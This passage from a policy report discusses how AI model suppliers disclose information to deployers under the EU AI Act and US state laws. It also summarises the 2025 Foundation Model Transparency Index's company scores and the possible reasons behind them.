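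Schnurr proposes matching the method of disclosure to the sensitivity of the information. Suppliers would publish general facts, share test results under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive material, such as a safety classifier's thresholds, only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Article 25(4) requires the supplier to inform the company responsible for the high-risk system, so it does not provide for disclosure to outsiders. Schnurr thinks contracts could allow for a private auditor, but sending the information to a regulator instead of that company would need official guidance.

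### What developers publish in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures how much developers tell the public. Its researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering how each company built its main model, the model itself, and its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers collected the information for the other six, including Anthropic, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

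| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is not due only to changes in companies' behaviour, because the researchers also changed many of the indicators and added new companies. But some companies did stop disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reported the computing power and energy it used for training.

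The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may mean business customers get more information because they ask for it. But companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort each company put into the exercise.

Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, although Annex XII requires developers to describe it to companies that build on their models. Developers may still have complied, because they can send the description privately and the Index counts only public information. Companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly on downstream topics such as usage policies. The Code may have encouraged them to disclose more, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

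A bank would still lack telemetry even if the developer of its model scored highly. IBM scored 95 because it publishes a great deal about its model, but this doesn't mean its customers can find out which server produced an answer.

Recent state laws in the United States add little for deployers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new one and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. A bank can read the published report, but the developer does not have to send it the incident notice. Colorado's 2024 AI law was originally closer to the European approach, requiring developers of high-risk systems to give deployers documentation on training data, known limitations and testing. In 2025 legislators postponed its start, so a bank would need to check the current text before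 relying on it. As originally passed, neither law gave deployers a right to data on individual requests.
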